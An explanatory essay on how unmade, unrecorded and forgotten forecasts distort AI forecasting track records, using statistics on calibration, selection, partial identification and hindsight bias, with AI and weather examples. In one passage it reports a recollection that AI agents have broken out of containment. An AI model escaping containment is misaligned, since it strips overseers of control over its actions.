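# How Unmade, Unrecorded and Forgotten Forecasts Distort AI Track Records

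## What a forecasting track record counts and leaves out

A forecasting track record is the set of forecasts a person or group has made, together with the outcomes, used to judge their accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the number of forecasts that came true divided by the number made. The numerator is fairly easy to count because people remember and repeat predictions that came true. The denominator is much harder to count because many expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) stay in someone's head or sit in a document that nobody opens again. Forecasts that belong in a track record but are absent from it form its missing denominator.

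Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, is known for one successful forecast. In a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he took the side that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. That year Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard with 35 points out of 42. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, and Yudkowsky's is the only correct one. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a list of 44 failed claims, has three entries for him. His record is therefore one out of one on the Ledger and none out of three on Keenable's page. Combining them into one out of four would not help much, because the Ledger's editors pick prominent forecasts and Keenable's pick failed ones. Neither site tries to list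 everything Yudkowsky has predicted about AI, and it is doubtful that anyone could after his decades of essays and interviews.

### Hit rate, calibration and Brier score

The hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true. On the Ledger, it is one in five, or 20%. It treats every forecast as a definite claim that something will happen. Many forecasters give probabilities instead, and those need other measures.

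Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) uses the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition, under which a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

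Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions about AI, giving 80% to five developments, of which four happen, and 20% to five others, of which one happens. If the 80% answers count as predictions, the hit rate is four out of five. The forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, as far as ten questions can show. The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the eight answers on the right side of 50% and 0.8² = 0.64 for each of the other two. These errors total 1.60, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.16.

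If the one 80% forecast that failed disappears, say because the newsletter that published it has shut down, the hit rate for 80% forecasts rises to four out of four. The forecaster now looks too cautious, and the Brier score improves to 0.96 ÷ 9, or about 0.11. A reader who sees only the nine surviving answers can't tell that a tenth is missing. In general, the size of the error depends on how much more likely a failed forecast is to disappear than a successful one.

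### The four cells

Meteorologists sort yes-or-no forecasts into a table with four cells, and the same table works for AI.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster expected it | Hit: an AI at the gold-medal standard of the IMO by 2025 | False alarm: AI in place of radiologists by 2021 |
| The forecaster did not expect it | Surprise: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | Correct negative: no ultraintelligent machine by 2000 |

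The false alarm comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The surprise is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI system Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that just before the announcement, the forecasting website Metaculus still showed a date around 2035, though many of its users do not keep their numbers up to date. Anyone who doubted I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made the correct negative forecast. In the mid-1960s, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century.

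Different questions require different parts of the table. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, works through an invented year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 surprises and 222 correct negatives. Of the 120 forecasts of rain, 68% came true. Of the 105 rainy days, forecasters had predicted 78%. Meteorologists call the 78% the "hit rate" and the 68% the "success ratio", but here "hit rate" means the 68%. The difference matters when people ask who saw an AI development coming. They start from the event and look back for forecasts of it, which leaves out false alarms, so a commentator can do well simply by predicting many things.

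Correct negatives can also inflate a track record. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* retells the case of Sergeant John Finley, who began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States in March 1884. In a table of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were right, but a critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts came true. His overall accuracy was high because 2,680 of the forecasts were correct negatives.

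Finley recorded his forecasts of "no tornado". Glahn (2005) explains that for modern tornado warnings the number of correct negatives is unknown, because a forecaster forecasts "no tornado" by not issuing a warning. Researchers have had to invent a unit for counting these forecasts, such as one every ten minutes while radar shows a tall enough storm. Silence about AI has no natural unit either, and it is more ambiguous than a weather office's silence, because a person who never mentioned ultraintelligent machines may have thought them impossible or may never have thought about them. The weather service does know its false alarms, since local staff check for a tornado after a warning, but few people do the equivalent for an AI prediction.

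When an event happens on a particular date, people look back for forecasts of it. Within days of the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz had gathered what forecasters expected beforehand. A non-event, meaning a development that someone feared, hoped for or forecast and that had not happened by the stated date, doesn't prompt this kind of search. There was no particular day on which the ultraintelligent machine failed to appear. The only deadline came from Good's own wording, and a forecast without a deadline gives nobody a reason to look back. So both the reputation for foresight and the complaint that nobody saw something coming are based on events that happened.

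Memory seems to work in a similar way. *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (Madey and Gilovich, 1993) reports four experiments in which people who did not know when the relevant events were due remembered confirming information better than disconfirming information. Recall was more balanced when people knew the timing. The experiments concerned expectations in general, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is for AI.

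Some false alarms become famous, usually when a prominent person attached a date. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects them, including Good's. It is an outcome-selected list, meaning that someone chose the entries after the outcomes were known. Its hit rate is zero because it includes only failed predictions. A fixed question list avoids this selection because its organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers and later score them all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on one such exercise, with 421 forecasters.

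### Where forecasts drop out

Before a belief can count in a track record, someone must hold it, state it, write it down, preserve it, find it again, resolve it and score it. It can drop out at any of these stages.

People hold many beliefs that they never state. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Authors who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but those who expect it later have no reason to, because it won't exist yet in the year they are describing. Someone who reads all ten books will find five forecasts, centred on the 2020s, even though the group's median expectation is 2050.

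Other beliefs are spoken but not recorded. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), a computer scientist recalls that twenty years earlier, colleagues used to say that an AI takeover without warning was implausible, and that the time to panic would come when AI agents broke out of containment or solved a Clay Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. AI has now done both. The evidence that those colleagues said this is one person's memory.

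Hinton's spoken 2016 forecast about radiology was written down, but the Ledger's source for it is a December 2022 article that quotes it. If a less famous speaker had made the same remark, probably nobody would have quoted it six years later.

Web pages change, so a forecast published online may not be preserved in its original wording. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) grades a forecast published in March 2025 and links to a copy in a web archive. That copy dates from February 2026, so on its own it establishes only what the page said then, not what it said when it was published.

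A forecast can be preserved and still be overlooked. Good's paper has survived for six decades, but jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had only seen people cite its paragraph about an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with a bolder claim, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

The next step is resolution, the ruling on whether the event happened. A question is unresolved until it gets a ruling, and annulled if the organisers cancel it. Resolution can take decades. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is scheduled to resolve in January 2100. A similar question, Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), was due to run until the end of 2079 but resolved in February 2025 because the event had happened. Judges can score a question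 as soon as the event happens, but must wait until the deadline to score it if the event doesn't happen. The resulting distortion is called early-resolution bias.

Finally, someone has to enter the ruling in the right person's record. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has a bet with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer will have passed the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. Kapor's side is a reverse prediction, a forecast that something will not happen by a given date. According to AI Impacts, a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recorded the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil, not Kapor. A tally based on that entry would mark Kurzweil right or wrong in 2029 and leave Kapor out. AI Impacts has since tried to remove such errors from the data.

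### Never made, never recorded, or lost

"Nobody predicted this" can describe three different situations. People may never have stated the forecast to anyone, they may have stated it without recording it, or they may have recorded it but the record was later lost, forgotten or withdrawn. A search would find nothing in all three cases, but the chances of repairing the track record are very different.

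No search can recover a forecast that nobody made. Asking people afterwards what they had expected is a poor substitute, because by then they know the answer. Aaronson complains about people who respond to each new AI achievement with "no one ever denied that" when they had denied it themselves. It is better to ask beforehand, and to ask everyone, including people with nothing striking to say. Surveys do this, and AI Impacts estimates very roughly that the median dates for human-level AI in surveys are less than a decade later than those in public statements.

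People can partly recover a forecast that nobody recorded, because listeners may remember it or someone may have mentioned it in a letter. They usually recover the gist, as with Aaronson's colleagues, but seldom the probability or the date needed to score it.

Recorded forecasts are the most likely to be recovered. Recovering a forgotten one may only take reading it, as jefftk did with Good's paper in a morning. A lost or withdrawn one can be recovered only if someone copied it in time. A retraction leaves a visible notice, but a quiet deletion, which removes or alters a published forecast without notice, gives nobody a reason to look for the earlier version.

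### Why AI forecasts are especially exposed

All these losses can produce survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that remain visible after some selection. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) gives the standard example, from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald's analysis of bombers that returned from missions led to the advice to reinforce the places where they had no damage, rather than the damaged ones, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Missing AI forecasts are harder to account for than missing bombers because there is no full count of forecasts like an air force's count of the planes that took off.

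Long horizons make the problem worse. Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Over that time, websites close, people change careers, and a forecaster may not live to see the outcome. Luu, who reviewed old predictions by well-known futurists, observes that only a tiny fraction of the people now making forecasts 10 to 50 years out have any track record. Most of them have no forecasts to score yet, because none of their predictions has reached its date.

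A track record can leave out a forecast that survives in full because its wording is too vague to score. In a talk in the 1950s, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That forecast had a deadline, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions now lists it. Simon also made a far larger claim, that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". Open Philanthropy (2016) found it unclear what this meant and noted that it came with no explicit timeline, so there is no date on which anyone could mark it wrong. A record built from scorable statements will therefore tend to count forecasters' precise claims against them and omit their vague ones.

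Even a dated forecast can be open to dispute. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao expected that "2026-level AI, when used properly" would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. AI Beat's *The 2026 prediction* (2026) calls this a specific prediction, and after the Riemann proof most judges would probably count it as a hit, but a hostile one could still dispute "trustworthy" or "used properly". For Hinton's forecast, the verdict may depend on the choice of test. The Ledger quotes him as saying that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but it tested whether demand for radiologists, or their number, had fallen by about 2021. Their number had grown, so the Ledger counted the forecast as a miss, although its test measured employment and not how well the software read scans.

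## How missing forecasts change a measured success rate

Suppose someone made 100 forecasts about AI and 20 came true, a success rate of 20%. Years later, a reader finds 80% of the correct forecasts, because the forecaster kept repeating them, but only 10% of the incorrect ones. That leaves 16 correct forecasts and 8 incorrect ones, so the forecaster seems to have been right 67% of the time. If a hostile collector had compiled the record and the two percentages were swapped, the reader would find 2 correct forecasts and 64 incorrect ones, a success rate of 3%.

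### The odds formula

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A hit rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Let N be the number of forecasts, h the true hit rate, a the chance that a hit survives into the record, and b the chance that a miss does. On average the record will contain N × h × a hits and N × (1 − h) × b misses. Dividing the hits by the misses cancels N and leaves

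observed odds = true odds × (a ÷ b).

In the example, a ÷ b is 8, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2, or two hits for every miss. With the survival rates swapped, a ÷ b is 1/8 and the odds fall to 1/32. The table shows the apparent hit rate for two forecasters at several values of a ÷ b.

| Survival of hits ÷ survival of misses | True hit rate 20% | True hit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3% | 11% |
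| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | 67% | 89% |
| 30 | 88% | 97% |

Both columns contain an apparent hit rate of 67%. A reader who sees only the surviving forecasts can't tell whether the forecaster is right 20% of the time and hits survive eight times as often as misses, or is right 50% of the time and hits survive twice as often.

When hits and misses disappear at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the hit rate is unbiased, but it becomes less certain as more forecasts go missing. With all 100 forecasts, the standard error on a hit rate of 20% is 4 percentage points, and with ten left it is about 13. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, similarly show that multiplying every study's chance of publication by a constant does not change the mix of published results. They estimate that in experimental economics and psychology, journals were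 over 30 times more likely to publish statistically significant results than insignificant ones. For studies finding that minimum wages reduce employment, the ratio was about 3. Because the ratio varies so much between fields, one taken from another field is not a reliable estimate for AI forecasts.

Drug trials show how the ratio affects a measured success rate, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a complete record to check against. Companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to the agency. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with journal reports. Of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, 15 were positive. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7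 of the other 15. Someone reading those reports would count 15 successes in 22 trials, or 68%, when the true figure was 50%. For older antidepressants, journals had accurately reported nearly all the positive trials but only 11% of the rest. At those reporting rates, the formula gives a measured success rate of 90% when the true rate is about 50%.

The formula does not cover failures that are reported as successes, which happened with two of the newer trials. The FDA judged both negative, but one article reported them together with a positive headline finding. A reader who accepted that finding would count 17 successes in 24 trials. Similarly, someone can later describe a missed forecast as a hit, which is easy when the wording was vague. This adds a success to the count as well as removing a failure.

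The formula still works when some hits are more likely to survive than others, because a and b can be averages. Famous people's forecasts, for example, last longer than other people's. But comparing two forecasters is only safe if the ratio of a to b is the same for both. If it is 8 for both, forecasters with true success rates of 20% and 50% will appear to score 67% and 89%, which keeps them in the right order. If it is 8 for the weaker forecaster and 1 for the stronger, the weaker one will appear better, at 67% to 50%.

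Medical researchers create this kind of distortion on purpose. As *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (2007) explains, case-control studies of rare events oversample people who had the event so that there are enough cases to study. The researchers can correct for this if they know the rate at which they sampled each group. Readers can't make the same correction for AI forecasts because nobody set the rates at which those forecasts stay on record.

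### Bounds when the outcomes are unknown

Even without the survival rates, we can set limits on the true hit rate if we know how many forecasts are missing. Suppose a forecaster has 12 recorded forecasts, of which 8 came true, and a numbered newsletter shows that they made 20 more whose text is lost. If all 20 failed, the true hit rate is 8 out of 32, or 25%. If all 20 came true, it is 28 out of 32, or 87.5%.

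The gap between the lowest and highest possible success rates always equals the share of forecasts that are missing. Here the gap is 62.5 percentage points (from 25% to 87.5%) because 20 of the 32 forecasts are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989 for data with missing outcomes. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, calls such limits worst-case bounds because they rest on no assumptions about the missing cases. The bounds are often wide, but they do rule out some claims, such as that this forecaster was right 90% of the time.

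Collecting more forecasts does not narrow the range if the same proportion is missing. A forecaster with 80 hits in 120 recorded forecasts and 200 missing has the same bounds, 25% and 87.5%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make this point about surveys, where adding respondents does not help if the same proportion refuse to answer. Narrowing the bounds requires different data, such as a copy of the lost newsletters, or an assumption about the missing forecasts.

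The most convenient assumption is that the missing forecasts did as well as the recorded ones, which puts the forecaster's true success rate at 67%. This assumption is also the most doubtful, because misses may disappear more easily than hits. Dominitz and Manski cite a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable conclusions. They prefer weaker assumptions, such as a limit on how much people who ignore an election poll differ from those who answer it. If the success rate of the missing forecasts is within 20 percentage points of the recorded rate, the true rate is between 54% and 79%. If the missing forecasts were no more successful than the recorded ones, it is between 25% and 67%. This last assumption seems fair for a record that forecasters keep of themselves, but not for one compiled by their critics.

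For most people who write about AI, the number of missing forecasts is unknown. Andrews and Kasy call a record censored if outsiders know how many cases are missing but not their results, and truncated if outsiders see only the surviving cases. Records of public AI forecasts are mostly truncated, and as the possible number of missing forecasts grows, the bounds on the success rate widen towards 0% and 100%. Researchers can sometimes estimate the number missing from the overlap between independent lists, but they still have to decide what counts as one forecast, which is hard with interviews and passing remarks.

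### Perfect records by chance

Chance can also produce a perfect record, even when no forecaster loses or hides part of their own. Suppose 1,024 people answer the same ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each answer. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one person will do it, and ten more will get nine right. If only the person with the perfect record publishes it, readers see ten correct forecasts out of ten, while the full record is 10,240 guesses, of which about half were right.

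The streak is therefore less impressive the more people tried. If only 20 people had tossed coins, there would have been about a 2% chance of one of them getting all ten right, so a perfect record would be fair evidence of skill. With 1,024 people, we would expect one perfect record from luck alone. The number of people who have privately guessed at the future of AI is unknown but surely much larger than 1,024. A better check is to give the same person ten new questions. Someone who had only been lucky should get about five right.

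The calculation assumes that each answer has an even chance of being right and that people guess independently, and neither assumption holds for AI forecasts. Someone who says "no" to ten unrelated developments, each with a 10% chance of happening, will have a perfect record 35% of the time, so a streak of correct "no" predictions may take very little luck. People who write about AI also read the same papers and each other's work. If all 1,024 people gave the same ten answers, usually none of them would have a perfect record, and occasionally all of them would.

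Luck can affect who wins a forecasting tournament even when every forecast is on record. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 events. The typical gap between a contestant's probabilities and the true ones ranged from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' scores varied more, and a few of them happened to err in the direction of the actual outcomes.

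The result weakens if even the best contestants make sizeable errors, and it assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous thinks is unrealistic. He quotes a study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues which found that the top performers in real geopolitical tournaments stayed accurate for two more years, so their success was not only luck. AI commentators have usually answered far fewer than 100 scorable questions, and readers often hear about them only after a success, so their records are probably weaker evidence of skill than a tournament win.

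### The forecaster's dilemma

In the cases so far, whether a forecast went missing depended on whether it came true. People can also choose which forecasts to check by whether the event happened. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 possible AI developments a 10% chance, and ten of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but if reporters write only about those ten, they will find that the forecaster thought every one of them unlikely. An alarmist who gave all 100 a 90% chance would look accurate on the same ten.

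| Forecaster | Brier score on the 10 events that happened | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (10% each) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Alarmist (90% each) | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Lower scores are better, so the alarmist wins easily on the ten events but loses badly on the hundred. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Forecasters who know that people will check only the disasters have a reason to exaggerate, because honest forecasts can make them look incompetent. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

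Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know and a part that was pure chance. The "perfect" forecaster predicted the knowable part. The "extremist" used the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large error given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

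The same researchers found similar reversals in real data when they compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The model that forecast growth best over the whole period did worse than a simpler one when they counted only the quarters with the lowest growth. When they counted only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. Denrell and Fang had earlier found a related pattern among human economic forecasters.

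The incentive to exaggerate can be calculated. Lerch and colleagues show that if a forecaster's score carries a weight that depends on the outcome, the best strategy is to multiply the honest probabilities by that weight and rescale them to sum to 100%. For a yes-or-no event, this is the odds formula again. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, and expects people to check 80% of the events that happen and 10% of those that don't, forecasting 67% gives the best average Brier score. If people check only events that happen, the best forecast is always 100%.

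The dilemma is worst where events are hard to predict. When chance played only a small part in the simulation, the perfect forecaster did best even among the extreme outcomes. Chance may also play a small part in some AI questions, such as next year's score on a benchmark that has been rising steadily. It played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which took forecasters by surprise.

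Lerch and colleagues conclude that scoring all the available cases is arguably the only remedy. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, turns this into a procedure by grouping forecasts by stated probability rather than by outcome. An evaluator would collect every forecast of 10% and check whether about a tenth of the events occurred. Tichy's main example is supermarket sales. If an evaluator picks out the items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast for them will have been too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. Ideal forecasts would be too high as well, so this doesn't show that the forecasts were faulty.

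Grouping forecasts by stated probability also helps when some are missing. If newspapers print 90% forecasts and ignore 50% ones, the 90% group is still a fair test of calibration, provided that the newspapers chose before the outcomes were known. Selecting forecasts by outcome makes the test unfair. By the formula, with a survival ratio of 8 in favour of events that happened, a perfectly calibrated group of 30% forecasts will appear to have come true 77% of the time.

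Evaluators who care mostly about extreme events can give them more weight without discarding the other cases. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the record*, which compares four AI weather models with a leading physics-based system on temperature and wind records set in 2022. Their main score counts only the part of a forecast beyond the old record, but it covers every case, so predicting a record that does not occur also worsens a system's score. For heat two days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 was 21% better than the physics-based system on this score. When they scored only the cases where a record was broken, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse.

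The gap between the two scores was wider for heat far beyond the old records. WeatherNext 2 was 61% better than the physics-based system on the score that covered every case, but 18% worse on the score that covered only broken records. The physics-based system had predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred, and scoring only the broken records left out those false alarms. False alarms may not explain the whole reversal, because the two scores also differ in how much of each forecast they cover. Only 28 observations went that far beyond the old records.

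Van Velthoven and colleagues use the same reasoning to question an earlier study, which found that AI weather models underestimate record-breaking weather, and do so by more when the record is broken by a wider margin. They prove that even an ideal forecast of the average would underestimate outcomes selected for being extreme. The underestimates alone are therefore not evidence that the models can't go beyond their training data.

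These remedies work for weather and groceries because organisations in those fields can keep every forecast and observe every outcome, including uneventful ones. A reader who tries to group all the public AI forecasts made at 10% will mostly find those about events that made the news. AI developments may also be less independent than the example of 100 events suggests. A single research advance could cause thirty of them at once, and a forecaster who had sensibly given each a 10% chance would look badly calibrated even on a complete record.

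### When silence counts against a forecaster

Forecasters often choose which old forecasts to mention. Economists have studied a similar choice by companies, which can reveal or withhold what they know about their prospects. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises an argument from Milgrom (1981) that everyone will end up disclosing. The company with the best news reveals it. Investors then infer that the silent companies have worse news, so the company with the next best news reveals it too, and so on.

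Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose at first only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, and anyone judging them will assume that grade, so every silent student above 2.9 does better by revealing their own. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal their grades too. This continues until only the student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain by revealing it.

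The argument breaks down if some students have no transcript and can't prove it, because an observer can't tell whether a silent student has bad grades or no grades to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. Dye's answer, as presented in Smith's lecture, is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information. If half the students have no transcript, the cut-off from Smith's equations is about 2.83. Students with lower grades stay silent, and observers treat them as if they had 2.83. If 90% have no transcript, observers treat silent students as if they had 2.97, almost the overall average of 3.0, even if their actual grade is 2.0.

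The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If a commentator announces ten predictions for the year and reviews only six in December, readers know about the other four and can assume they went badly. But if a researcher wrote down a private guess in 2021 that AI would not win a mathematics medal for decades, nobody knows to ask about it. Most people have no written AI forecast, so the researcher's silence doesn't stand out. Someone whose private guess was correct can produce the old notes and take the credit.

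Both models assume that whatever people disclose is true, for instance because an auditor checks it. Private forecasts can seldom be checked this way. If someone claims to have expected the Riemann proof but has no dated text, the audience can't check the claim. It may therefore give no credit for a real but undated success or, if it is trusting, some credit for an invented one.

The students also know their grades before they decide whether to speak. Forecasters who publish in advance don't yet know which forecasts will fail, so they can't hold back only their failures, though they can still hold back forecasts they think are likely to fail or embarrass them.

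Finally, the models apply only if the audience considers why information might be missing. Investors have a reason to do this because they have money at stake. Casual readers of AI commentary probably don't do it, so a commentator could probably leave out the four failed predictions without much harm to their reputation.

Smith also describes a version of the model, due to Verrecchia (1983), in which disclosure has a drawback and people stay silent when the gain from speaking is too small to outweigh it. If revealing a transcript were as bad for students as losing 0.2 grade points, those below 2.4 would keep quiet even if everyone knew they had a transcript. A forecaster might have to spend an afternoon searching old files, and would be more willing to do so when the search is likely to turn up a success.

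Smith cites research finding that managers volunteer bad news more often than these models predict, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits from shareholders. Some AI forecasters publish reviews of their own mistakes, and reputation is a plausible motive for them too. They face little threat of a lawsuit, since hardly anyone can sue a commentator for failing to mention an old prediction.

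## Experiments on remembering forecasts and judging forecasters

If nobody wrote a forecast down, people have to rely on memory, and by the time anyone asks, the forecaster usually knows what happened. Even an honest forecaster may then misreport the forecast. Audiences have a related problem, because they often first hear of a forecaster through one striking success. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, though not with AI forecasters.

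### Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union

In February 1972, just before President Richard Nixon's visit to China, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to give a probability, from 0 to 100%, for each of fifteen possible outcomes. These included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, and the United States opening a permanent diplomatic mission in Peking without recognising the Chinese government. For the same paper, *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), they also collected probabilities for fifteen outcomes of Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union that spring, such as an agreement on a joint space programme, some of them from students at the University of the Negev.

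The students did not know that a memory test would follow. Between two weeks and almost eight months later, the researchers gave them the same outcomes in a different order and asked them to repeat the probabilities they had given before. Students who could not remember a number were to give the one they would have chosen on the eve of the trip. They then marked which outcomes they believed had happened. Only 53% of the original participants were in class for the second round, but some of the others replied by post, bringing the total to 116.

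Fischhoff and Beyth checked whether each student's memory errors were mostly towards the outcome or away from it. For events they believed had happened, 74% of students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, which is not clearly different from the 50% that random errors would produce.

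To estimate the size of the shift, the researchers fitted a straight line to the median recalled probability for each original probability. For events that students believed had happened, the recalled percentage was 54 plus 0.37 times the original. For the others, it was 7 plus 0.63 times the original. These lines give the following values.

| Original probability | Recalled, if the student believed it happened | Recalled, if the student believed it did not |
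|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 60% | 76% | 45% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

The figures are rough, since some of the medians rest on five answers or fewer. Ordinary forgetting also pulls very high and very low numbers towards the middle. But forgetting alone would affect both columns in the same way, whereas a 20% forecast was remembered as about 61% or about 20%, depending on the outcome.

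A shift of this size would greatly change a track record. Someone who gave 20% to an event that happened has a squared error of 0.64. If they remember having said 61%, the error falls to 0.15 and the forecast looks right. Most of the students' surprises, the events they had thought unlikely but that happened, disappeared when they recalled their forecasts. Of the events they had originally given no chance, 10% happened, as did 16% of those they had given 5%. When Fischhoff and Beyth used the recalled probabilities instead, very few of the events given less than 30% had happened. False alarms were less likely to disappear, as students still remembered giving high probabilities to some events that never took place.

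Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this difference. They suggest that people remember news of a non-event less well, or don't notice it at all. The recalled probability of an unlikely event also has little room to fall. But part of the difference may be specific to these trips. They produced fewer concrete results than many observers had expected, so students may have remembered being surprised by what did not happen. The students also had a list of outcomes in front of them, which someone looking back on their own expectations about AI would not have. Madey and Gilovich's experiments suggest that this person would more readily think of the expectations that came true.

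The effect of delay is less clear. Among students who waited months, 84% showed the bias for events they believed had happened, compared with 67% of those who waited two weeks. For events they believed had not happened, the figures were 51% after months and 64% after two weeks. A summary by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence is therefore mistaken in reporting that delay strengthened the bias for both kinds of event. Neither difference quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the students who waited longer mostly came from a different class, so the delay may not have caused either difference.

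After the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth asked another 64 students, who had made no predictions beforehand, what probabilities they would have given. For events they believed had happened, about two-thirds gave probabilities that were mostly higher than the median predictions of the students who had made forecasts. Stating a forecast once without keeping a copy therefore seems to do little to prevent the bias. The result also casts doubt on any attempt to fill gaps in AI track records by asking people what they would have said five years ago.

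Psychologists now call this effect hindsight bias, and Bernstein (2016) credits the Nixon study and another by Fischhoff with launching research on it. Fischhoff and Beyth's explanation is that people who know an outcome look for reasons it occurred, and forget or reinterpret whatever doesn't fit. When they try to recover their earlier view, they start from what they believe now and don't adjust far enough. Fischhoff had earlier told people how various events turned out and asked them to answer as if they did not know. They still gave higher probabilities to the reported outcomes than people who really did not know.

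### Experts on the Soviet Union

Experts can make the same mistake. In 1988 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, asked experts to estimate the chance that the Soviet Communist Party would have to give up its monopoly on power within five years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In 1992 and 1993 Tetlock reminded the experts of the question and asked what they had answered. On average they recalled a probability 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. This is Tetlock's own account, from the book *Superforecasting*, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*.

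The passage gives an average and one extreme case but not the number of experts, and it covers only one event, which happened, so it can't show whether the experts' memories would also have shifted if the event hadn't happened. It does show that specialists' memories of their forecasts on a question in their own field can shift a lot after four or five years. If memories of AI forecasts shifted as much, a researcher who in 2021 gave a 20% chance to an AI winning a mathematics medal by 2025 would now remember having given it about 50%.

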